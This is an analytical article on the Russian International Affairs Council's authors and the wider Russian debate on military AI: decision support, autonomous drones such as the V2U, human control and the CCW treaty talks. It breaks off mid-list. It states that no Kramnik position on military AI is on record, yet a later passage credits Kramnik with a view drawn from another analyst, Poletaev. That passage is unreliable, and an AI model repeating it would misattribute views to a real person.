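# Ilya Kramnik and the Russian International Affairs Council's debate on artificial intelligence in warfare

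## Who Ilya Kramnik is and what he has published at RIAC

Ilya Kramnik is a Russian military analyst. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) is a Moscow think tank that publishes analysis and comment at russiancouncil.ru. Some of it covers military AI, meaning software that perceives, analyses or chooses on behalf of armed forces, whether inside a weapon or in a headquarters. Searches for Kramnik's name together with artificial intelligence, drones and robotisation turn up no article by him on that site. He is also missing from *Authors*, RIAC's English list of contributors, where his name would fall between Alexander Kramarenko and Oleg Krivolapov in Russian alphabetical order. A Russian-language piece may still exist, but without one to cite, there is no basis for attributing a position on military AI to him.

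Kramnik's author page at the Russian business magazine Profil, *Илья Крамник*, describes him as a military columnist and a research fellow at IMEMO, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for world economy and international relations. It mentions no post at RIAC. In his 6 November 2026 article for the magazine, about the arms industry in Siberia and the Far East, he argues that Russia should make industrial development east of the Urals a priority for the coming decades.

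IMEMO's director, Fyodor Voytolovsky, and the head of its Center for International Security, Aleksey Arbatov, are both members of RIAC. Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at that centre, has written for RIAC about AI in the Russian armed forces. Kramnik also works at IMEMO, but that is not evidence that he shares Stefanovich's views.

### The Russian International Affairs Council

RIAC is close to the Russian state. Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, chairs its Board of Trustees. Igor Ivanov, foreign minister from 1998 to 2004, was its president from 2011 to 2026. One of its vice-presidents, Evgeny Buzhinsky, is a retired lieutenant-general. Its listed members include the Russian ambassadors to India and the United Kingdom, a deputy finance minister and several members of the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. Some of the listed job titles are probably out of date, since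 two people appear as rector of the same Moscow university.

Dmitriy Trenin is now president of RIAC. According to *Dmitriy Trenin*, his biography on the council's site, he served in the Soviet and Russian army, worked as a liaison officer with the Soviet forces in Germany, taught at the Military Institute in Moscow and sat on the delegation at the Geneva talks on nuclear and space weapons. As a civilian, he was a research fellow at the NATO Defense College and chaired Carnegie's foreign and security policy programme. He is also academic supervisor of an institute for military economy and strategy at HSE University in Moscow.

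RIAC's authors probably do not speak for it as a rule. Its author list includes Lavrov, the former British defence secretary Desmond Browne, and Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, and no single position could cover all three. A signed comment on the site is best read as its author's own opinion. That does not make RIAC independent of the government, since the foreign minister heads its trustees and it can still choose which foreigners and critics to publish.

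A working paper under the council's own name carries more institutional weight. RIAC's main early working paper on AI was No. 44, *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* (Карелов, Карлюк and colleagues, 2018), on the international and social consequences of the technology. Ivanov, then RIAC's president, was the paper's editor-in-chief. Kramnik is not among its five authors.

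### The basic terms

Arguments about military AI often go wrong because people use one word for several arrangements. Nadibaidze (2022) names three of them in the title of her report for the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*. To see how they differ, suppose that engineers add sensors, motors and a computer to a ZU-23, an anti-aircraft gun that Russian soldiers fire at drones.

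The least autonomous arrangement is a decision support system, which gathers and analyses data and proposes options while a person decides. It would help a gun crew by combining sound, radar and video, filtering out a flock of birds, showing where the remaining drones are heading and suggesting which to engage first. The crew would choose the target and fire.

According to Russian accounts, part of this is already in use. Gennady Krasnikov, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, described it in an interview for РИА Новости's *ИИ помогает в борьбе с вражескими беспилотниками, рассказал глава РАН* (2026). Инютин's *Глава РАН сообщил о пользе ИИ в борьбе с вражескими беспилотниками* (2026) reports him as saying that AI processes data from acoustic sensors, radar stations and video and filters out false targets, which helps the defenders see which way drones are moving. Krasnikov was describing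 data analysis and did not say that the software chooses targets or opens fire, though a headline about "AI in air defence" can easily give that impression. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov spoke of AI's active introduction into air defence in June 2026, according to Москва 24's *Белоусов рассказал об активном внедрении ИИ в ПВО* (2026), but that phrase could also cover anything from a better display to a gun that fires without an operator.

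Automation means that a machine carries out steps fixed in advance. Once the crew has picked a drone, the gun must point ahead of it, because the shell takes time to arrive. Suppose the drone is 1,200 metres away and crosses the line of fire at 50 metres per second, and the shell averages 800 metres per second. The shell flies for 1,200 ÷ 800 = 1.5 seconds, in which the drone covers 75 metres, so the barrels must point that far ahead. A computer can work this out and drive the motors many times a second without using AI or choosing anything.

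An autonomous machine chooses its own actions within a task, without an operator directing each step. The crew might tell the gun to watch a sector of sky until morning. The software would then decide where to search, which of three drones to track first and when to drop a track that looks like a decoy. The gun could do all this and still wait for a soldier to fire, so "autonomous" does not necessarily mean "fires on its own".

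If the crew lets the gun fire as well, it comes close to what diplomats at the United Nations call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, and the gun illustrates some of the difficulty. A soldier decided to switch it on and set the sector, but did so hours before the shot. Its intended targets have nobody aboard, so it might not count as "lethal", although it could kill people if it mistook a light aircraft for a drone.

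States also disagree about whether such weapons are desirable. *Военные автономные системы*, the record of a training debate at Russia's Diplomatic Academy (Дипакадемия), sets out both positions. Some states expect autonomous systems to save lives and follow the laws of war better than people do. Opponents expect indiscriminate attacks and a disregard for human dignity, and want a ban before the weapons spread. The participants argued assigned sides, so their arguments do not show what the academy's staff believe.

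Human control is a person's practical ability to understand, approve, change or stop a use of force. Suppose sensors detect a drone 3 kilometres away, flying straight at the gun at 50 metres per second. It will arrive in 60 seconds. If the software needs 15 seconds to identify it, and the crew must open fire while it is still a kilometre (20 seconds) away, they have 25 seconds to look at the evidence and decide. If three drones arrive together, they have about eight seconds for each, and the soldier who presses the button may be doing little more than approving the software's identification. Such numbers are plausible. Инютин gives a Russian count of 403 Ukrainian drones flying towards the Moscow region in the twelve hours to the morning of 10 October 2026. That averages one every 107 seconds, though they were spread over many guns and other defences, and drones seldom arrive at even intervals.

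Russian commentators cite the operator's decision as a safeguard. In *Военный эксперт не увидел рисков при внедрении элементов ИИ в боеприпасы* (2026), a report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, the air-defence historian Yuri Knutov discussed the Kub-10ME, an attack drone with a 10-kilogram warhead, a range of 100 kilometres and what he called elements of AI. He said the operator still decides whether to strike. From this we know who approves the attack, but not how long the operator has, what the screen shows, or whether a cancelled attack really stops. At 100 kilometres, all of this depends on a data link, whereas a gun crew could look with their own eyes.

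The worry about losing such control predates the current war. Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, raised it at a 2017 round table held by the PIR Center (ПИР-Центр), a Russian security think tank that Buzhinsky chairs. In remarks published in the center's *Unrecognized threats of military robots* (2017), he said that one of the main questions about lethal autonomous systems was what the loss of human control over the use of force would mean and what would follow from it.

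## Decision support, the speed of war and autonomous weapons

### What the software does for a commander

Russian forces use a set of linked digital services called Svod. Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister in charge of digital development, described it in a November 2026 interview with the newspaper Kommersant, *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* ("AI has already become a factor in military superiority"). Svod shows troops the current electronic, air and engineering situation (roughly, who is transmitting or jamming, what is flying and where the obstacles are). Units fighting on the same axis can also use it to pass targets to each other. Much of this is data sharing, which doesn't require AI.

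Shcherbinin distinguishes Svod from an automated troop control system. Svod informs people, including ordinary soldiers, but does not direct troops. This makes it a decision support system in the terms used above.

Defence Minister Belousov had ordered Svod into every force grouping by September 2026, and Shcherbinin says the ministry met the deadline. But he says only that all six groupings used Svod's services "to one extent or another", which would be true even if a few headquarters in each used one of them. He adds that the ministry still has to bring in more users and more levels of command. When a soldier reports a fault, the developer corrects it and sends the update to everyone, so fixes spread quickly, but presumably new mistakes would too.

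Ukraine's equivalent makes heavier use of AI. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a shared system called Delta, to which manufacturers increasingly have to connect their drones. A network of acoustic sensors, Zvook, supplies reconnaissance data, and a text-analysis tool, Griselda, extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. CSIS estimates that AI replaces 99 percent of the human labour in sound and text analysis, though this figure does not measure accuracy.

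A system meant to inform a commander can come close to choosing for them. PIR Center's *Hacking the Future* discusses Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel used in Gaza between 2023 and 2025. Lavender analyses intelligence data, so it is nominally decision support, yet the chapter covers it under the heading "AI Will Decide Who Survives". Whether the heading is fair depends on how closely an officer examines the output before acting on it.

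Russian military researchers have doubts about machine advice. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, reports their argument that a neural network learns from a sample limited by what experts know and what official manuals contain, so it will propose solutions from within that sample and miss the inventive, risky ones that a commander under stress might find. This argument is strongest against a small network trained on manuals. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Russian developers now adapt general models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. The argument is weaker against these models because they were trained on far more than military documents.

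### Whether it speeds up war

The defence ministry says publicly that a human commander always takes the final decision. Bendett says a ministry document of March 2023 establishes human control over many aspects of military AI. He also doubts that people will keep making good decisions as the pace of war rises, and notes that some Russian experts expect their army to move entirely from human to machine decision-making. In 2020 the deputy director of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that funds experimental military technology, predicted that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster and more accurately.

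A hypothetical example shows the source of the pressure. A headquarters that needs 30 minutes to strike a target buys software that identifies targets in one minute.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 min | 2 min |
| Identification | 10 min | 1 min |
| Approval | 15 min | 15 min |
| Strike | 3 min | 3 min |
| Total | 30 min | 21 min |
| Approval as a share of the total | 50% | 71% |

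The software has not shortened the time an officer takes to approve a strike, but it has made approval by far the slowest step. Even instant identification would only cut the total to 20 minutes, so any further large gain has to come from approval. The other three steps take six minutes, which leaves the officer nine minutes if enemy launchers move after 15, and four if they move after ten.

The volume of targets adds to this. An analyst who needed ten minutes to identify each target could identify six an hour, and with the software can identify 60. An officer who spends 15 minutes approving each target can still handle only four an hour. Reviewing all 60 in an hour would take 15 such officers, or one officer who spends a minute on each.

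The headquarters could instead spend the nine saved minutes on checking, so that approval takes 24 minutes and the strike still happens at minute 30. And if the officer spent twelve of the original 15 minutes waiting for someone to answer a telephone, a system like Svod could remove the wait without reducing the time spent thinking. The statement that the commander decides could describe any of these arrangements, including the one-minute approval.

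The Economist warned in December 2026 that robotised military systems can decide faster than people can weigh the consequences, so a clash between two armies using AI could escalate out of control. The Russian business outlet РБК reported the warning in *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026). In the invented example, if each side answers every strike as soon as it can and a human must approve each one, a reply takes 21 minutes and fewer than three strikes fit into an hour. Without human approval, a reply takes six minutes and ten strikes fit. A government that needs an hour to convene and telephone the other side would then face a much larger battle by the time it got through.

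Svod, as Shcherbinin describes it, neither fires nor gives orders, so it could not produce The Economist's scenario by itself, though it could shorten the steps before approval. For the scenario to happen, armies would also have to drop the approval step or reduce it to a formality, and both sides would have to respond immediately. Armies often hold back because they are short of ammunition or want to see what the other side does.

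The war in Ukraine offers little evidence on whether fast software could turn a border incident into a war, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting at full scale when these systems arrived. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, has raised a related concern. TASS quotes him as saying that "remote warfare" lowers the threshold for using force and blurs moral responsibility. If he is right, leaders would start more clashes, as well as having less time to stop them.

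### How far weapons should act alone

Armies want drones that can work without an operator largely because of jamming. Suppose a pilot uses a camera feed to steer an explosive drone along a road chosen by a commander. The pilot sees a truck about a kilometre ahead and marks it on the screen. According to CSIS, targeting software can lock on from an average of one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres earlier, and from two kilometres in the best conditions.

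Then a jammer cuts the radio link. The software follows the truck from one camera frame to the next and steers towards it. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, the drone covers the last kilometre in 40 seconds. A person chose the target, and the software only works out how to reach it. But nobody can call the drone off during those 40 seconds, even if the truck turns out to be carrying wounded soldiers.

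Now suppose the jamming starts earlier, before the pilot has marked a target. Engineers and commanders will have decided before the flight what the drone does next. They may have set it to land or turn back, which is plain automation. Or they may have set it to continue along the road and attack the first thing its recognition software labels as a truck. In that case the software selects the target, within limits people set by choosing the road and the category.

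Both kinds of weapon seem to be in use. In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) found that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep guiding themselves after losing contact with the operator. They also cite Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that search for and select their own targets. Cheap drones that choose their own targets are much newer than navigation by camera. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing images of the ground with stored ones in the 1980s.

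#### The Ukrainian strike figures

The best-known figures are for drones that finish an attack a pilot began. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right if the starting rate is 20%, but from 10% the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. This is consistent with the reported success rates, since a unit would expect to use five to ten drones per hit at 10–20% and fewer than one and a half at 70–80%. The match doesn't independently confirm either claim, because both may come from the same people. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology.

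"Success" is also defined generously here. CSIS says that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", not on a particular point of a vehicle. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's War Room, reports a rise in accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%. The two sources give similar final rates but different starting rates, and pilots' skill and the amount of jamming probably explain some of the difference. There seems to have been some gain, but a sevenfold gain requires an unusually low starting rate.

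These figures are about navigation. In the period CSIS studied, up to 2024, people still decided whom to attack, and CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield. The figures therefore strongly support letting a drone complete an attack on a target that a pilot has chosen, but they are not evidence that letting the drone choose the target would work as well.

#### The V2U and what came after

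The evidence had changed by April 2026. Bondar, also writing for CSIS, judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and was continuing to develop it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found an onboard computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. In use, the drones flew through areas where jamming blocked navigation, appeared to select their own targets and coordinated in groups using visual markings.

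The missing radio shows that nobody could steer or recall the drone. It does not show that software chose the target, because a drone without a radio could also fly to coordinates or look for a building that a person had selected. The claim that software did choose it rests on the computer and on behaviour observed from outside. Much of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which is fighting Russia and has reason to publicise Russian weapons that kill civilians. Bondar checked it against more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with foreign experts, and "likely" seems about right.

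In July 2026 Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, had described an attack by a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. In September, RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026) quoted him on files his side had recovered from Molniyas. Most were encrypted, but some contained the names of things the software could recognise, including "tank", "railway" and "locomotive". He said the software could also recognise the premises of Nova Poshta, a Ukrainian parcel company. An operator could tell such a drone to find a railway, follow it until it met a train and hit the locomotive.

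If the list is genuine, it is stronger evidence of target selection than a missing antenna. It also shows how civilian objects can get into a weapon's target categories before launch. Beskrestnov's inference that the V2U's neural networks are growing is weaker. He bases it on the drones' storage, which has increased from 128 gigabytes to as much as four terabytes. But he also says that they run version 5 of YOLO, an old image-recognition network that takes up well under a gigabyte. The extra space is more likely to be for maps or recorded video. Both outlets are Russian, RT is state-owned, and a Ukrainian admission that Russia is ahead suits them.

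*The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, says that Ukraine has reportedly done this too, hitting supply routes around Mariupol in June with Hornet drones that locked on and struck without human intervention. The phrase "locked on" leaves some doubt about whether people had picked the targets beforehand.

#### Who answers for the choice

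McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Because drones can be jammed, those incentives seem strongest for moving targets deep behind the front, where a radio link is hardest to keep. A person can select a bridge or a fuel depot before launch, and the drone needs no link afterwards. A pilot can mark a truck a kilometre away before the link is lost. Deep behind the front, the people who launched the drone also know least about who is near the target.

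Medvedev objects to handing over the choice at all. TASS quotes him as saying that algorithms lack mercy and compassion and do not "(yet!)" possess consciousness. Russia appears to be using the kind of weapon he describes, so his remark is a poor guide to Russian practice. Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy, by contrast, told an April seminar reported by PIR Center (2026) that AI is "merely a tool" and that responsibility for killing lies solely with the people behind it.

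Kozyulin's principle is sensible, but the second version of the jammed drone makes it hard to apply. The commander chose the road, the engineers chose the training pictures and somebody else decided what the drone should do without a signal. If it hits a school bus, each of them can say they did not choose the bus. The principle would have more effect if, before launch, armies named one person to answer for everything the drone may select in that area. That person would have a reason to keep the area small and the list of categories short.

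### What AI leaves unchanged

Vasily Kashin, who directs a centre for European and international studies at HSE University and is a member of RIAC, thinks people expect too much of drones, commercial information technology and AI in war. Kommersant's *Развитие ИИ может способствовать широкому применению ядерного оружия* ("The development of AI may contribute to the widespread use of nuclear weapons", 2026) summarises his October column. Many observers, he writes, see the spread of these technologies as a revolution that will make older weapons and tactics obsolete. He cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has said that future wars will be fought by networks of different drones joined by AI.

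Kashin calls this a dangerous illusion. He argues that AI will probably be one stage in a longer transformation of war, neither the first nor the last, and that drones and AI will set off other, more important changes in weapons, tactics and the war economy. As evidence, he notes that manufacturers are already mass-producing microwave and laser weapons against drones, along with automated artillery and machine-gun systems, and he expects this to be only the beginning.

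The countermeasures help his case in a way the summary does not spell out. Autonomy makes jamming useless against a V2U that has no radio to jam, but a shell or laser beam works as well on a drone with no operator as on one with a pilot.

Other sources support him. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. By CSIS's figures, the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

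However, this evidence is old. Ten months after ISW's publication, Bondar judged the V2U likely to be fully autonomous, and the Hornet reports followed two months later. In October 2026, РБК-Україна's *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026) discussed President Zelensky's warning that AI software could take over battlefield decisions within months. Zelensky has an interest in making the matter sound urgent, but the trend of the past two years supports his warning.

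Some of the countermeasures also weaken Kashin's argument. An automated gun that tracks and engages drones is a further step towards machines fighting machines. If crews cannot react quickly enough to a group of autonomous drones, the defence will need more autonomy too, and AI will have changed both sides of the fight. It is also uncertain whether the defence will catch up. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (2026), Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the Russian General Staff, and Ruslan Pukhov, who directs a Moscow defence think tank, describe a "drone revolution" that is likely to deepen because the ability to use drones is outrunning the ability to defend against them. But they agree with Kashin about AI. They credit cheap, small components and better networks for the revolution, and expect AI to remain secondary for a long time.

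The disagreement is partly about wording. Kashin accepts that war is being transformed but denies that AI is at the centre of the transformation. His position seems sound as a description of the war up to 2025 but weaker as a forecast.

Kramnik is more convincing when he says that older tasks have not gone away. Sergei Poletaev, a Russian analyst, said in Говорит Москва's *Аналитик спрогнозировал наделение беспилотников наступательными функциями* (2026) that drones now do the work of small-calibre artillery, replacing mortars, machine guns and anti-tank missiles. He called this a revolution, but only in one sector of land war, and thought drones were still several years from being able to take part in an assault.

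Ukraine has come closer to an unmanned assault than this implies. CSIS reports that in December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the attack destroyed the positions. But people operated the machines remotely, and the surviving robots then went back behind Ukrainian lines instead of holding the positions.

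Armies also still depend on factories and suppliers, some of them in hostile countries. The V2U may be able to operate without a link to an operator, but Russia still has to obtain the chips to build it. Bondar found that, among 705 AI-related components that investigators identified in Russian drones, American companies had supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory.

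## How RIAC's authors disagree about military AI

Three older texts on RIAC's site contain most of the disagreement. Karelov and four colleagues published working paper No. 44 in 2018. Kozyulin wrote his article on autonomous weapons that autumn, between a UN meeting in August and another due in November. Stefanovich's article on AI and nuclear weapons is undated, but it is probably from 2018 or 2019, because he cites research from 2018 and calls the army's ERA technology park newly created.

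A newer report on RIAC's site, *"Rewiring": Artificial Intelligence and Power in Global Politics*, comes from the Valdai Discussion Club, a different institution. Anna Sytnik led its young Russian and Chinese authors, who took part in a club programme in 2024–2025. Timofey Bordachev, the club's programme director, introduces the report there. He argues that AI now affects how much power states have, what their leaders decide and how they carry decisions out. He also calls the report academically neutral and says that, unlike almost everything else on the subject, it is not corporate or state propaganda. That claim is the weakest part of his case because he is vouching for his own club's work.

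Neither Bordachev, in his introduction, nor Kramnik, in any known text, takes a side on whether AI threatens nuclear stability, whether a person must approve each use of force, or whether states need a treaty. The view that older weapons still matter is Kashin's, not Kramnik's.

### Whether AI threatens nuclear stability

Stefanovich starts from an official definition. The Strategic Missile Forces operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, and their encyclopaedia defines military AI as a field of research in which models, systems and devices imitate human perception and reasoning. It lists three areas of use:

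- decision support systems
- "intelligent" weapons, mainly missile guidance
- expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge, apply it to new problems and explain the answer

Some of the uses Stefanovich describes are mundane, such as a neural network that predicts how long missile components will last. Researchers presented it in 2018, but ran the full-scale test on air-conditioning equipment. Other uses are closer to the decision to launch, such as early warning, where AI would estimate the size and source of an attack and help plan a response. Stefanovich also discusses Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system for passing on launch orders if an attack has cut off the leadership. He says a human always remains in the chain, but he considers a fully automatic retaliatory strike technically feasible and thinks the idea could return if relations between the nuclear powers worsened quickly.

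Stefanovich is more worried about officers who keep their formal role but base their judgements entirely on a machine's conclusions. In an invented example, three officers must all agree that an attack is real, and each wrongly sees an attack in one false alarm out of ten. If they judge independently, all three will be wrong in one false alarm out of a thousand. If they all trust the same AI summary, and it is wrong in one false alarm out of ten, all three will be wrong in one out of ten, so requiring three officers gives no more protection than requiring one. Stefanovich also worries about an enemy corrupting the data behind such a summary, which would deceive all three officers at once.

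Even so, he concludes that AI will probably strengthen strategic stability. He reasons that AI helps missiles to survive, hit their targets and get through defences, and that stability, as the Russian Foreign Ministry understands it, rests on assured retaliation. His weak premise is that accuracy helps only the retaliating side. Suppose a country has 100 missile silos and its opponent aims two warheads at each. If each warhead has a 50% chance of destroying its silo, independently of the other, about 25 silos survive. At 90%, only about one survives, which gives the country a strong reason to fire its missiles before the warheads arrive.

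Stefanovich later took a more cautious view, which is easier to defend. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Russia in Global Affairs, 2025), he argues that such technologies are neither strictly stabilising nor strictly destabilising. Much depends on how a state would use them and how large a threat its rivals perceive.

Kozyulin is more pessimistic. He sorts the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons into three groups: they remove people from decisions to use force, damage strategic stability, and leave less time for strategic decisions. He takes his definition of strategic stability from a 1990 Soviet-American declaration, which described it as a relationship in which neither power has an incentive to strike first. He argues that autonomy is spreading into every kind of weapon, that non-nuclear weapons are taking over strategic tasks, and that cheap components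 will spread the technology and start another arms race.

Many of his examples, however, have little to do with AI. The American B61-12 nuclear bomb, the X-37B spaceplane and hypersonic vehicles would worry a rival even without machine learning. His third group of examples is more convincing. Once computers analyse the intelligence and draft the options, he writes, people may be left with only a button to press to approve the machine's decision. The programmes he cites as evidence, Maven, COMPASS and Diamond Shield, are all American. Stefanovich describes much the same danger from the Russian side, so the two authors' real disagreement is about whether better missiles are reassuring.

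### Whether a person must approve each use of force

Sheftelovich, one of Karelov's co-authors, wrote in the working paper that short-range air and missile defences already fire without a human decision because operators react too slowly. Modern anti-ship missiles can also divide targets among themselves by importance. Sheftelovich expected the next step to be robots that automatically recognise and track targets, then decide for themselves whether to attack.

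The chapter also explains why that step is risky. A recognition program learns a fixed set of categories from labelled examples, and may later encounter an object that fits none of them. It is hard to make the program notice this and create a new category. Small changes to an image can also mislead it, and researchers have fooled face recognition with harmless-looking glasses. Identifying targets is easier for a missile-defence gun than for a drone searching a road, because few civilian objects fly at a ship as fast as a missile, while the drone has to distinguish its targets from tractors, ambulances and burnt-out trucks.

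Kozyulin reports the usual objections to removing people: machines may break the laws of war, lack sympathy and leave nobody clearly liable. But he doesn't conclude that a person must approve every strike, and his remark about the single button suggests that such a rule might achieve little.

Stefanovich does not ask for approval of every strike either. In 2025 he said that abolishing all autonomy in combat systems was unrealistic, though he accepted that AI blurs human responsibility for killing. He wants states to be more open about how decisions pass between an operator and a weapon, for example in air defence. He also called it rather cynical of the United States to press for "meaningful human control", mainly over nuclear command, because it wants to use AI there itself. His criticism of Washington may be fair, but it is not an argument against the rule. He notes that China had also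 backed the idea to some extent.

### Whether states need a treaty

The texts contradict each other on this question. In their introduction, Karelov and colleagues say that treaties govern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while military AI remains in a "grey zone" of international law. They see a real danger of an arms race and doubt that states will restrain themselves, because they think the temptation to get ahead is too strong for humanitarian concerns to matter much.

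That last premise is too strong. States were also tempted by chemical and biological weapons, but they still made the treaties mentioned in the introduction, and they banned blinding lasers as well. A better argument would be that states more readily give up weapons they do not expect to need, and drones are plainly useful. The paper carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' own and may differ from RIAC's, so the "grey zone" is not the council's official view.

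Kozyulin thinks the law has no gaps that states must fill immediately. He calls the existing rules exhaustive, citing the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, the ban on disproportionate attacks, and Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which concerns new weapons. He also cites the Martens clause of 1899, under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience still apply where no specific rule does.

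Kozyulin himself reports the weakness, which is that governments interpret their own obligations, and experts fear they will do so in their own favour. For example, a commander might send out a drone that chooses its own target on a road. The law forbids the commander to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, but it does not specify how many hours before the strike the commander may make that judgement, or how long a stretch of road it may cover. One army could settle on ten minutes and a kilometre, another on a night and a province, and both could claim to obey the law.

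Stefanovich wanted new law, at least for encounters between the autonomous systems of different states, such as two unmanned submarines that meet at sea. He proposed additions to existing conventions and bilateral agreements to prevent incidents. By 2025 he was suggesting smaller steps, with states declaring on their own what they consider acceptable and experts agreeing on a glossary. His reason was that universal rules are hard to reach, so he seems to have lowered his expectations more than changed his mind.

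### The Geneva talks and Russia's position

The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Two of its five protocols ban particular weapons, and the other three restrict others. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

A group of government experts met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to finish a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that most countries there supported the draft, but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, according to two diplomatic sources.

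The Washington Post followed with a longer account on 26 September. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) says the Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Post reported that delegates had removed requirements for AI to work "predictably" and "reliably", passages on ethics, and a condition that people check targets chosen by an algorithm before an attack. The Russian news site Lenta.ru also reports the Post's broader charge that the United States and Russia had in effect blocked work on a binding agreement.

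That charge needs some qualification, because the September text was never going to be binding and the group did adopt a report. Kommersant describes the report as containing agreed basic concepts about what such weapons are and how states may use them. The two countries did weaken the basis for later negotiations.

In comments to Lenta.ru, Kozyulin defended the edits. He said Russia and the United States were correcting the document by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law, after other experts had diluted it with language on human rights and ethics. He said everyone values human dignity, but asked how it could be turned into specific treaty provisions.

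It's a fair question about dignity, but it does not explain the other deletions. A requirement for a person to check each target before an attack is about as specific as a treaty provision can be, and engineers can test whether a system is reliable. The requirement for human checks would also have had practical consequences for Russia. If the V2U chooses its own targets, as Bondar thinks likely, nobody can check them, because the drone has no radio.

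Kozyulin's principle is that people are responsible for what AI weapons do, and in a second Lenta.ru article he presented it as Russia's position. He added that the state shares that responsibility with individuals and commanders, and that states should be the main regulators.

This argument is about responsibility, whereas the deleted clause was about control. A court can hold a commander responsible for a strike that nobody could have stopped, but only after the people on the school bus have died. Responsibility may make commanders more careful if they expect an investigation, but they may not expect one when the state that carried out the strike is also the main regulator. Kozyulin's academy belongs to the Foreign Ministry, and here he explains the ministry's policy more than he tests it.

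The ministry's reasons are close to what he wrote in 2018. Oleg Postnikov, who heads its arms control department, told Interfax in October that Russia does not support "radically minded states" seeking an immediate ban, and that international law already applies fully to these weapons. His deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, told RIA Novosti on 16 November that the time had not come for further restrictions, and he saw no need to adapt existing rules.

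The argument that the time has not come for new rules suggests that Russia might accept them later, once the weapons are better understood, while the argument that existing law is enough implies that they will not be needed. The second argument also misses the main disagreement. Le Poidevin reports that states already agree that humanitarian law applies but disagree about whether it is specific enough. Russia has also opposed measures short of a treaty. It voted against a UN resolution on military AI that provided, among other things, for a three-day exchange of views, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

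The CCW's review conference opened on the day of Vorontsov's remarks. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a new protocol within a year. The United States favoured a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 won majority support and was then weakened. By two o'clock on the last night, the draft mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and it left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

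Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates told him about closed meetings. But the Associated Press also reported, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), that states had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. "Blocked" therefore describes November better than September. States may still adopt binding rules in 2028, but only if neither Russia nor the United States objects.

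Among RIAC's older texts, Kozyulin's view of the law matches this policy, but the working paper's "grey zone" and Stefanovich's call for additions to conventions do not. Both of these, however, date from years when Russia had less to lose from a rule about drones.

### How the debate compares with Russian and Chinese military writing

In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, published at the end of December, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) looked at a much larger body of writing. Their Russian sources are mainly articles in military journals from January 2014 to October 2024, plus foreign-policy journals, official documents and news. Their Chinese sources include academic books and articles and the army's newspaper. They marked references to AI, grouped them by theme, and condensed the themes into "core assumptions" that recur in each country's debate.

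They found seven such assumptions in Russia:

- AI will improve command and control.
- Robots will take over more of the fighting.
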